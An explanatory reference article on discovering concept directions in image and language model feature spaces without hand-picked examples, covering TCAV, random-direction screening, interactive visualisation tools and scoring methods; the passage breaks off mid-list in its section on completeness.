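# Discovering concepts in neural network feature spaces without user-specified examples

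## What is a concept direction, and why search for one without example images?

A neural network that classifies images is built in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before it into new numbers. The last layer gives a probability for every class the network can choose, such as zebra or fire engine. The numbers that the earlier layers produce are called activations. Researchers who want to know what leads a network to answer "zebra" usually pick one layer and study its activations. The list of activations that an image produces at that layer is the image's *feature vector*, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's *feature space*. Its dimension, d, is the number of activations in the layer.

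A layer can produce many activations for a single image. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, studied a layer of GoogleNet, a widely used image classifier, that produces 528 activations at each of 19 × 19 positions, or 190,608 per image. Some methods keep the positions separate, so that each patch of an image (or each token of a text, roughly a word or part of one) gets its own feature vector.

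A *direction* in this space is a unit vector v. The inner product v · z, a weighted sum of the d activations, gives the position of a feature vector z along v. A *concept direction* is a direction that someone has labeled with a concept, such as stripes. If the label is right, the feature vectors of images with stripes lie further along v than those of images without, and moving a feature vector along v has about the same effect on the later layers as adding stripes to the image.

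### Do concepts correspond to directions?

Searching for concept directions assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in feature space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the term has only recently become popular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The idea dates back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction separated male words from female ones. Early results depended heavily on the choice of test. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

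The claim has a strong form (every feature a network uses is a direction) and a weak form (some are). Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples that refute the strong form, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition on a spiral. The weak form is safe, but partly because almost nothing could refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems right. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) cautions that in image models, even where a flat boundary separates a concept's values, there may be no consistent direction for manipulating the concept.

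In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate, which could easily be mistaken for evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers were trained to tell *my* stones from *your* stones, so a direction did exist, but for a slightly different concept from black and white.

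### TCAV, step by step

The usual way to get a concept direction is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV can test, for example, whether stripes matter when a network classifies an image as a zebra.

The user starts by collecting pictures of striped things, plus a second set of random pictures. Running both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer gives two clouds of feature vectors. The user then fits a linear classifier, that is, a flat boundary w · z + b = 0 that puts the striped cloud on one side and the random cloud on the other as well as it can. The vector w stands at right angles to this boundary (it is the boundary's normal) and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept direction:

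$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Now come the zebras. For each zebra image x with feature vector z, the user computes how fast the zebra probability changes when z moves a tiny step along v. This is the *sensitivity* of class k to the direction at that image:

$$S_{v,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{p_k(z + \epsilon v) - p_k(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla p_k(z) \cdot v$$

Here p_k(z) is the probability of class k that the remaining layers compute from z. The step is taken in feature space, and the image itself stays the same. In a toy space with d = 2, suppose the gradient of the zebra probability is (0.3, −0.1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, so a step of length 0.01 along v raises the zebra probability by about 0.001.

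The *TCAV score* is the share of the class's images whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k(v) = \frac{\#\{x \text{ in class } k : S_{v,k}(x) > 0\}}{N_k}$$

where N_k is the number of images in the class. If 80 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity to the stripes direction, the score is 0.8. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence on the class, near 0 as a mostly negative one and near 0.5 as neutral. Only signs count, so 80 barely positive sensitivities earn the same 0.8 as 80 large ones.

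Kim and colleagues took the derivative of the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Janik and Sankaran take the derivative of the probability, which is what "sensitivity" means here. The two derivatives can have opposite signs. (This follows from elementary calculus, but the argument comes from neither paper.) If s_j is the rate at which class j's logit changes along v, the probability p_k of class k changes at the rate p_k (s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j). Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.5 each for zebra and horse, and a direction raises the zebra logit at rate 1 and the horse logit at rate 3. The zebra probability then falls at rate 0.5, even though the zebra logit rises.

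Schnoor and colleagues also distinguish between whether a layer encodes a concept and whether the network uses it. They judge whether the layer encodes stripes by how accurately the linear classifier separates the two clouds, and whether the network uses stripes to predict zebras by the sensitivities. A layer may well encode a concept that plays no part in predicting a given class.

### What the random images are for

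A linear classifier returns a direction for any set of pictures it is trained on. With 190,608 dimensions and a few dozen images, some flat boundary will perfectly separate almost any two groups of pictures, even if the pictures within each group have nothing in common. (This follows from geometry and is not a finding of the papers here.) Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a test. They train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. If the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5, they discard the concept. The test rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one GoogleNet layer.

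Random images can also replace the concept images. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test in which a user builds "random concepts" from random images, scores them, and counts stripes as relevant only if the stripes score differs significantly from the random scores. A set of scores from meaningless directions is called a *reference distribution*. This test agrees with a comparison against 0.5 only if random concepts score around 0.5.

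Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same concept and network may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, only because the random pictures differ. They recommend averaging over several runs.

There is decent evidence that the method works when the user already has the right concept. Kim and colleagues built a set of zebra, cab and cucumber pictures with captions written into the image, and trained four networks on versions with different rates of wrong captions. They then used accuracy on pictures without captions to see which networks had come to rely on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the experimenters had put both possible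 explanations, the image content and the caption, into the pictures themselves, so they already knew which concepts to test.

### What the need for examples costs

The obvious drawback of example images is the work of collecting them. Janik and Sankaran list this requirement among TCAV's limitations, and Wenkmann and Garreau note that annotated concept images are expensive, while random images are free. Broden, a standard collection of annotated images, averages about 50 per concept. For some concepts, though, the work is small. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to find that arms mattered for the class "dumbbell". Pictures of stripes or arms can be collected in an afternoon. Collecting examples of a sign of disease in retinal photographs, another of their applications, is harder because the person choosing the pictures has to be able to recognise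 it.

The direction learned for a concept also depends on which example images are chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2023 work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which different image sets could produce quite different directions for the same concept.

A larger problem is that users can test only the concepts they think of, and a good score for one doesn't rule out that another matters far more. Yeh and colleagues warn that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the decisive one is never found. In their extreme example, the input is m independent fair coin flips, and the model outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all m flips can reproduce the output exactly, but with one flip missing they can only guess. Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that one can recover from the chosen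 concepts alone, and in this example it drops from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. Real networks are surely less sensitive to one missing concept, but a low completeness score still shows only that something is missing, not which example images to collect next.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a more natural case. It learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for concepts from human chess theory, many of which older chess programs could already compute. They found many of these concepts, though the reconstruction tended to be incomplete. The paper also includes a first attempt to break the activations into parts without a list of human concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argued that studying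 AlphaZero through human concepts will reveal only the overlap between what people know and what the program has learned. They were interested in the rest of what it had learned.

### Exploring and confirming

Statisticians call an analysis confirmatory when it tests a hypothesis chosen in advance, and exploratory when it searches many possibilities for anything that stands out and produces a hypothesis from what it finds. TCAV is confirmatory, because the user chooses a concept such as stripes, collects examples of it and tests for it. Janik and Sankaran describe their own work as exploratory. They draw directions at random and screen them statistically, and they claim only weak identification across a range of possible concepts.

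Modest claims are warranted because the best of many scores will look good by luck. If 500 meaningless directions each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about 25 would pass.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make much the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild each feature vector from a few directions in a large learned set. They separate tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where it is an output, such as finding which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. In large comparisons on the first kind of task, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. The successes that Peng and colleagues collect are on the second kind. They acknowledge that this distinction may not explain every result. They also make clear that an "unknown" concept need not be new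 to anyone, since a researcher can know what surprise is without having guessed that it predicts clicks.

Once a search has found a concept and someone has described it in words, researchers can label data for that concept directly and test the claim without the activations. Some bad results from the search are therefore tolerable as long as this test follows, preferably on data the search did not use.

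### What is left when the examples go

Searching for a concept direction without user-specified examples still requires data, though nobody has to hand-pick a set of images, such as striped things. Scoring even a direction drawn at random from the unit sphere requires images, because a sensitivity is a derivative at a particular feature vector. The TCAV score also requires knowing which images belong to the class. Methods that learn their directions need a lot of data. For example, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of images, without needing labels.

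A direction also has to be given a name. *Discover-then-Name* does this in a separate stage, by matching directions to words from a large vocabulary. For text, Peng and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a language model receives passages that score high on a direction and passages that score low, and generates a description of what the high-scoring ones share. A language model can then label further passages according to whether they fit the description, and the agreement between these labels and the scores shows how good the description is. For images, the simplest way is to sort them by how closely they align with the direction and look at the top of the list. Kim and colleagues did this with a direction for "CEO" and a set of striped pictures, and the top three were pinstripes. A person still has to decide whether such a result makes sense, and Janik and Sankaran say that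 their methods do not fully automate the process.

A search of this kind has to propose candidate directions (directions not yet shown to stand for any concept), score them, and check what the high scorers mean. Schut and colleagues did all three with AlphaZero. They found each candidate by solving an optimisation problem for the sparsest vector that met constraints based on the program's network and its search through possible moves. They scored the vectors on how much information they carried that was specific to AlphaZero's games as against human games, and on whether another AI agent with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it. To check what the directions meant, they gave chess puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, the players got better at finding such moves themselves. This is some evidence that the directions stood for something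 a very strong player could learn, though it rests on four people and a before-and-after comparison.

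## How are random directions screened for concepts?

Janik and Sankaran posted their paper online in February 2022, but they label it as a contribution to an August 2019 workshop on explainable AI at KDD, a data-mining conference. TCAV was then less than two years old. Ghorbani and colleagues had just proposed a way to avoid hand-picking images by cutting existing images into segments and clustering the segments' feature vectors. Janik and Sankaran combine a statistical screen with an interactive plot, which they describe as a compromise between defining every concept by hand and automating the whole search.

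### Directions as genes

The idea for the screen comes from genetics. Researchers looking for genes involved in a disease may test thousands of them, expecting almost all to be irrelevant. They apply a correction that keeps the share of false positives among the selected genes below a chosen level, and can then study the short list more closely. Janik and Sankaran propose treating directions in feature space the same way, expecting most to be uninteresting and a few to stand out.

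The analogy with genetic studies is imperfect in ways that the paper doesn't discuss. A study can test every gene in a genome, but there are infinitely many directions, so a screen can miss an important one because nobody sampled it. Directions close to a relevant one also score well, because neighbouring directions have nearly the same sensitivities. A successful screen therefore tends to return groups of similar directions, and someone has to decide how many concepts they represent.

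The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a trained network, a layer and a class k. Run existing images through the network and compute the gradient of the class probability p_k at each feature vector.
2. Draw J candidate directions uniformly from the unit sphere in feature space. A textbook way to do this is to draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and divide the resulting vector by its length.
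3. For every candidate and every image, compute the sensitivity.
4. Summarise each candidate's sensitivities in a single score. The TCAV score is one option, though Janik and Sankaran used the standard deviation in their experiment.
5. Compare the scores with a reference distribution and flag the candidates that stand out.
6. Examine the flagged candidates and try to work out what they stand for.

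Extra candidates cost little, because the gradients don't depend on them. Suppose the gradients at n images form the rows of a matrix G, and the candidates form the columns of a matrix V. One multiplication then gives every sensitivity:

$$S = GV, \qquad S_{ij} = \nabla p_k(z_i) \cdot v_j$$

Screening another 500 candidates takes another matrix multiplication but no further pass through the network. The matrix form is elementary algebra and does not come from the paper. Janik and Sankaran do note that using random directions also saves work because a random direction needs no linear classifier.

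### A square with three classes

Janik and Sankaran tested the screen on artificial data, where it is clear what the classifier should rely on. They drew 2,000 points uniformly from a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Points within 0.25 of the centre form one class, the remaining points above the horizontal axis form the second, and those below it form the third. The central disc covers about 5% of the square, so it contains only about 100 points.

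About two thirds of the upper class's boundary is a straight horizontal line, and the rest curves around the disc. The lower class is its mirror image. Vertical movement should therefore matter most for these two classes, while a point can leave the disc by moving in any direction.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 20 units, enough to bring its training loss practically to zero. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU):

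$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)})$$

A unit thus outputs zero on one side of a line in the square, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the line. The 20 outputs make up the feature vector, so d = 20. A second set of weights turns this vector into three logits, which then become probabilities.

Janik and Sankaran drew 500 candidate directions and, for each class, computed their sensitivities at all 2,000 points. They scored each candidate by the standard deviation of its 2,000 sensitivities. To decide which scores were unusual, they used local false discovery rates, which estimate how likely a direction with a given score is to be uninteresting.

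A direction in 20 dimensions can't be drawn on a square, so they translate it back through the first layer's weights. Hidden unit j has a weight vector w_j with two components, and moving a point along w_j raises the unit's weighted sum. Janik and Sankaran therefore associate the jth axis of feature space with w_j. A general direction v becomes a mixture of the 20 weight vectors:

$$u = W^{(1)\top}v = \sum_{j=1}^{20} v_j w_j$$

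They scale u to length one and draw it as an arrow. For example, if there were only two hidden units, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), the direction (0.6, 0.8) would become (0.6, 1.6). Scaling this gives about (0.35, 0.94), an arrow that points mostly upwards.

The flagged arrows were mostly vertical for the upper and lower classes, but pointed in various directions for the disc, some of them close to horizontal. This is expected from the shapes of the boundaries. All three classes had the same 500 candidates, so the difference between the classes can't be due to which directions were sampled.

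Janik and Sankaran call the result qualitative validation and admit that the setting is simple. The translation is also rougher than the plotted arrows suggest, because it ignores the ReLU. In an example that is not from the paper, two units have weight vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) and no added constants. One is active only above the horizontal axis and the other only below it. The direction (0.71, 0.71) in feature space corresponds to distance from the axis on either side, which could easily matter to a classifier. But the two weight vectors cancel, so the translation gives no arrow. When the weights nearly cancel, scaling the small remainder to length one makes its arrow as long as the others.

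### Where in the data a direction matters

Janik and Sankaran also used the simulation to study where a given direction matters. They fixed the direction to the axis of the first hidden unit and clustered the points by their position in the square using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. They then computed the standard deviation of the sensitivities within each cluster.

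The clusters with the most variation tended to lie near the boundaries of the class. Variation was smaller along parts of the boundary far from the line where the hidden unit becomes active. Janik and Sankaran suggest that if this pattern holds beyond the simulation, researchers could use it to find samples near a decision boundary for which a particular concept is informative.

Most directions would produce much the same pattern in this network, as a little algebra shows. (The argument is not in the paper.) After the hidden layer there is only a linear map to the logits, so a step along v changes the logit of class j at the same rate s_j wherever the step begins. Where only two classes compete, the sensitivity of the first class's probability p is

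$$p(1-p)(s_1 - s_2)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and about 0.01 where p = 0.99. A network with almost no training loss gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 everywhere except near a boundary. Sensitivities are therefore largest near boundaries for every direction that affects the competing classes differently. Distance from the hidden unit's line has no direct effect on these sensitivities. Two parts of a boundary can differ only in which classes meet there and in how abruptly the probabilities change.

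In a deep network, several nonlinear layers usually separate the chosen layer from the output, and the rates s_j vary from image to image. The simulation does not show how well the screen works under those conditions, and Janik and Sankaran did not try it on a large network. Storing the gradients would have been easy. At the GoogleNet layer with 190,608 activations, the gradients for 500 images of one class come to about 95 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Coverage is a harder problem, because 500 candidate directions cover a sphere in 190,608 dimensions far more thinly than a sphere in 20 dimensions. Janik and Sankaran note that uniform sampling draws too few directions from dense regions.

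### Turning a direction by hand

For GoogleNet they built an interactive plot instead. They took 500 images from each of the first 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and recorded the activations and gradients of these 25,000 images at layer mixed4d. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each feature vector to two numbers. PCA finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them, and the plot uses the first two.

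Each image appears as a point, and the user chooses a direction by turning a black arrow that starts at the centre. The user also selects a class, whose points become larger and change colour as the arrow turns, blue for positive sensitivity and red for negative. Two dashed lines mark a wedge of adjustable angle around the arrow, and the page displays representative images from inside it. As the arrow turns, the user can immediately see whether a direction matters for the class and what the images in that direction look like.

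Computing with full gradients made the page too slow, so Janik and Sankaran stored only a low-dimensional projection of each gradient. This loses nothing for directions within the plot if the gradients are projected onto the same two axes as the images, although they describe it as an approximation. If a and b are those axes, any direction in the plot has the form αa + βb, and its inner product with a gradient g is α(a · g) + β(b · g), which can be computed exactly from the two stored numbers. (The paper does not include this derivation.) However, the user cannot explore directions outside the plot, because the arrow can only trace a single circle on a sphere in 190,608 dimensions.

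The main example is the class "flagpole". When the arrow pointed towards the flagpole images, the flagpole points turned dark blue, and the images along the arrow included masts and the support pillars of bridges. When the arrow pointed in a direction that turned the points red, the images showed nothing similar. Masts and pillars are sensible things to find near flagpoles, and nobody had to collect pictures of them. But the user had aimed the arrow at the flagpoles, and images with feature vectors near those of flagpoles will often look like flagpoles. The blue points are better evidence because they show that the network's output also responds to the direction. We still can't tell from one example how often a user would find something useful.

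Janik and Sankaran question whether a two-dimensional plot represents the feature space reliably. The first principal component explained only about 2% of the variance, and the second can't explain more than the first, so the plot shows at most about 4% of the variation among the feature vectors. They also fitted the PCA to just 600 images, three from each of the 200 classes. After centring, 600 points can vary along at most 599 perpendicular axes, so the rest of the feature space did not affect the plot's axes.

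They suggest several remedies, including linked plots of further components, nonlinear dimensionality reduction, and smaller networks. They also suggest calculating scores for many directions in advance and marking the promising ones on the plot, which would combine the screening with the interface. They did not test the interface with users.

They thought that networks with an encoder and a decoder would be especially suitable, because these squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer. In a sister project, *Interpreting Black-Box Semantic Segmentation Models in Remote Sensing Applications*, Janik, Sankaran and Ortiz (2019) studied a network of this kind, a U-Net, which finds buildings by assigning a class to every pixel. They linked a plot of the network's internal representations to the satellite images that produced them, and described their results as preliminary.

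*Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (Janik, Dodd and colleagues, 2021) looked for concepts in the middle layer of a U-Net that outlines parts of the heart. It cut heart scans into segments, grouped the segments' feature vectors into 65 clusters, and trained concept directions on selected clusters with the linear classifier from TCAV, rather than choosing directions at random. One cluster partly represented the right ventricle. Its TCAV scores were 0.48 for scans from patients with a past heart attack, 0.23 for those with a thickened heart muscle and 0.26 for those with an abnormal right ventricle. Each direction comes with the image segments in its cluster, which probably help a radiologist considerably in judging it.

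### What later tools let people do

Users had wanted help finding meaningful directions for some time. *Embedding Projector* (2016), which presents a program for viewing high-dimensional data, reports interviews with engineers and researchers who considered finding such directions worthwhile. The paper identified no existing tool that helped with this.

*GANzilla* (Evirgen and Chen, 2022), a tool for editing pictures of faces with the generative network StyleGAN2, is the work most similar to Janik and Sankaran's proposal. It also starts from random directions, but a person screens them. That is easier in a generative network than in a classifier, because a step along a direction produces a new picture rather than only new probabilities. The tool draws many directions, applies each to a sample face, and sorts the edited faces into clusters, six by default. The user picks the clusters that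 look promising. The tool then makes new candidates by averaging random pairs of directions from those clusters and adding some noise, and the process repeats.

A method draws its candidates from a *proposal distribution*. Janik and Sankaran's screen keeps this distribution uniform throughout, while GANzilla changes it with each choice the user makes, so later candidates resemble the ones the user liked. Even GANzilla's first candidates aren't drawn uniformly, because each alters only a small random subset of the network's style parameters, the internal numbers that control how the picture looks.

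Evirgen and Chen tested the tool on 12 people. In one set of tasks, participants saw faces before and after an edit and had to find a direction that reproduced the change. The directions they found matched the target more closely than most of 1,000 randomly sampled ones. In another set, they had to make faces look old, happy or surprised in whatever way they chose. They were satisfied with their results, which differed from person to person. A computer could also find a close match in the first set by trying 1,000 directions and comparing each result with the target picture, but it couldn't do this in the second set, which had no target pictures.

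Other tools let people browse concepts that an algorithm has already extracted. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used the segment-and-cluster method to collect 1,211 concepts from 143 classes in GoogleNet. An early prototype showed the concepts in a scatterplot, but the points overlapped and the clusters were hard to tell apart, so the researchers switched to a grid of hexagonal tiles.

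Ten people with no expertise in deep learning tried the system, in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. They rated it well for usability, but their comments while working were more informative. Some concepts had no recognisable theme, and participants who tried to make sense of them got stuck. Three were baffled by certain scores, such as those showing that a concept counted against the class "cab" in pictures the network had correctly classified as cabs. But a couple of participants noticed that pictures of tigers carried the label "tiger cat", although nobody had asked them to look for labelling errors, which is a good example of what open exploration can turn up.

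More recent tools work with sparse autoencoders. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a *latent*, has its own direction and activation pattern. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), a tool for models that process both images and text, arranges the latents' directions on a two-dimensional map and shows images that activate each one. Users can also change a latent's activation while the model runs to see how the output changes, a technique called steering.

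*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar map for the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents for each layer. Another language model wrote short descriptions of the latents, and the map places latents near each other if their descriptions have similar meanings. The descriptions can be incomplete. In one example, a latent described as referring to plants also responded strongly to "plant" in the sense of a factory, which suggests that it partly tracks the word itself.

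Twelve computer science students, all with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders, searched for the latent most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a topic of their own. Their average ratings on all ten questions were between 4.33 and 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it is hard to tell which parts of the system were most useful. The first task also gave them the concept in advance, so it tested lookup more than discovery. Li and colleagues acknowledge that guided tasks may not represent open-ended research and that complete beginners might have more trouble.

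*From Attribution to Action* (2026) found only two earlier works that had measured outcomes for users, one of them ConceptViz. It notes that the ConceptViz study covered the interface and general usability, but not how steering affects people's understanding of a model or their trust in it. In the other work, 190 people rated how strongly they perceived various emotions in text from a steered language model.

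*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, October 2026) comes closer to testing what people gain from directions they did not specify. It presents a writing tool that generates several answers to the same prompt, applies PCA to the language model's activations, and turns the one to three strongest axes into sliders. A second language model labels each axis, and sample texts show what lies at either end. Because the PCA is restricted to answers to a single prompt, the axes describe how those answers differ, whereas Janik and Sankaran's had to cover photographs from 200 classes at once. The tool was still slow, taking almost 15 seconds on average to apply a slider.

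Sixteen people used both this tool and a version with only a prompt box. With the sliders, they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and about the same success. They considered the suggested changes useful, yet 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them. This directly supports the claim that a search can offer people directions they would not have come up with, at least for writing style. It doesn't show that the labels are accurate, and Mallavarapu and Gu treat each slider as a hypothesis for the user to test. Because the other version had no sliders, the study also can't separate the value of these particular axes from that of having sliders. A version with sliders for random directions would have allowed that comparison.

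## What makes a candidate direction score well?

Janik and Sankaran's screen ranks candidates by a single score, so the choice of score determines which directions people examine. Some scores measure how a direction relates to the network's output, while others measure how easily a person could say what it stands for. A direction can score well on one kind and badly on the other, and even two scores computed from the same sensitivities can disagree completely.

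### Signs and sizes of sensitivities

The TCAV score is high when a small step along the direction raises the class probability for nearly every input. Reversing the direction turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 (if no sensitivity is exactly zero), so scores near 0 deserve as much attention as scores near 1.

Tied scores are a serious problem when there are hundreds of candidates. Janik and Sankaran found that for some directions, every sensitivity in the class was positive. These directions all score exactly 1, so the score doesn't distinguish strong ones from weak ones.

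Kim and colleagues mentioned that one could also use the size of the sensitivities, but left it there. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, uses the mean sensitivity over the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Janik and Sankaran chose the standard deviation. For n inputs with sensitivities S_1, …, S_n and mean S̄, it is

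$$\sigma(v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - \bar S)^2}$$

A direction gets a high standard deviation when its effect on the class probability differs a lot from input to input. This is different from having a consistently positive effect. For example, suppose d = 2 and a class has three inputs, at which the gradients of the class probability are (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

| Direction | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Standard deviation |
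|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 1.1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, −0.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.41 |

The TCAV score ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), and the standard deviation reverses the order. Many directions also tie on the TCAV score, because every direction within about 63 degrees of (1, 0), over a third of all directions in the plane, has a score of 1.

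Neither order is right for every purpose. If stripes raised the zebra probability at the same rate in every picture, they would be an excellent concept, but their sensitivity would have a standard deviation of zero. A direction with a sensitivity of 0 on 99 inputs and 1 on the hundredth would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it would rank above stripes if the largest standard deviation came first.

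On the other hand, the standard deviation can reveal concepts that the TCAV score misses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, object that TCAV assumes a first-order relationship between concept and output. They point to the coin-flip model, whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. With two coins, write c₁ and c₂ for the flips (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and let the probability of "odd" be c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, which is correct for all four outcomes. Its derivative along c₁ is 1 − 2c₂. The two outcomes in the class "odd" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the derivative is 1 and −1. The first coin therefore has a neutral TCAV score of 0.5 and a mean sensitivity of 0, although the answer depends on it entirely. Its standard deviation is 1. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

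The standard deviation worked in Janik and Sankaran's simulation partly because they differentiated probabilities, which change most near class boundaries, so a direction that separates two classes well has sensitivities that vary a lot. If they had used logits, as in the original TCAV, all 2,000 points would have had the same sensitivity to a given direction, because the network is linear after its hidden layer. All 500 candidates would then have scored zero.

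### The best direction without a search

If the standard deviation is the score, there is no need to look for the best direction at random. (The derivation is the reference's own reasoning and does not come from the paper.) Write g_i for the gradient of the class probability at input i and ḡ for the mean gradient. The sensitivities are S_i = g_i · v and their mean is ḡ · v, so their variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2 = v^\top\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)(g_i-\bar g)^\top\right]v = v^\top C v$$

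The matrix C in the square brackets is the covariance of the gradients. Among unit vectors, the one with the largest v′Cv is the leading eigenvector of C, and the variance it reaches is the largest eigenvalue. In the example with three gradients,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is (0, 1). The standard deviation along it is √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, the highest of any direction, tied only with its opposite, (0, −1).

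The calculation is feasible even for a large layer because it doesn't require constructing C, which would have about 36 billion entries at the GoogleNet layer with 190,608 activations. For 500 images, the leading eigenvector of C can be computed from the 500 × 500 matrix of inner products between the centred gradients.

By comparison, a direction drawn uniformly at random has an expected variance equal to the average of C's eigenvalues. In the simulation, every gradient is a combination of differences between the three classes' weight vectors. These differences span at most two dimensions, so at most two of the 20 eigenvalues can be above zero, and the average is at most a tenth of the largest. Two eigenvectors would have summarised everything the 500 candidates' standard deviations could show about a class.

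The TCAV score is even easier to maximise. If the gradients g_i are linearly independent, as one would expect of 500 vectors in a layer of that size, some vector v satisfies g_i · v = 1 for every image. Scaling v to length one keeps its sensitivity positive at every image, so its TCAV score is 1. A perfect score therefore means very little when someone found the direction by maximising that score, at least on the same images.

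An eigenvector may not match any concept a person would recognise. It may blend several concepts that affect the same class. Later eigenvectors are also perpendicular to the first, but the directions of related concepts are often far from perpendicular, as Kim and colleagues noted for brown and black hair.

### Pushing the activations

A sensitivity describes an infinitely small step. Researchers can also take a larger one by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, running the rest of the network, and comparing the output probabilities before and after. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution over the possible outputs and q is the distribution after the push, it is

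$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero if a push leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. If the push changes them from 90% zebra and 10% horse to 60% zebra and 40% horse, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) applied this measure to a small language model from 2019. At layer 6, it replaced each activation vector x with x + αv and raised α from 0 to 101. For scale, two real activation vectors in this layer are about 82 apart on average. It mainly measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without this change, averaged over two million tokens. The paper assumes that directions with greater functional importance change the output more on average. This is reasonable for common concepts, but the average could understate the importance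 of a direction that matters a great deal in a few rare texts.

For a small push there is a simple link to the sensitivities. A standard Taylor expansion, which is not in the paper, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_k \frac{S_{v,k}^2}{p_k}$$

where S_{v,k} is the sensitivity of output k. Since the sensitivities are squared, positive and negative ones can't cancel. A direction with the same strong effect on every input scores well here, although its standard deviation is zero. The score also covers all outputs at once, so a high value doesn't show which class the direction affects.

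The ranking may depend on how far the activations are pushed along each direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around the model's own activations, where small changes have little effect on the output. A short push may therefore make an important direction look irrelevant. A long push may produce activations that no real text would, in which case the change in output is poor evidence of how the model normally uses the direction. The 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues raises a similar concern, that altering a concept in an input can make the input unlike anything in the data.

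### Completeness

Completeness, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper, belongs to a set of directions rather than to a single one. They calculate it from the concept scores, meaning the positions of an input along the chosen directions, as follows:

1. Divide each input into parts, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words. Take the inner product of each part's feature vector with each concept direction, set values below a threshold to zero, and normalise the result.
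2. Train a small network g to turn these concept scores back into feature vectors. Yeh and colleagues used two layers with 500 hidden units.
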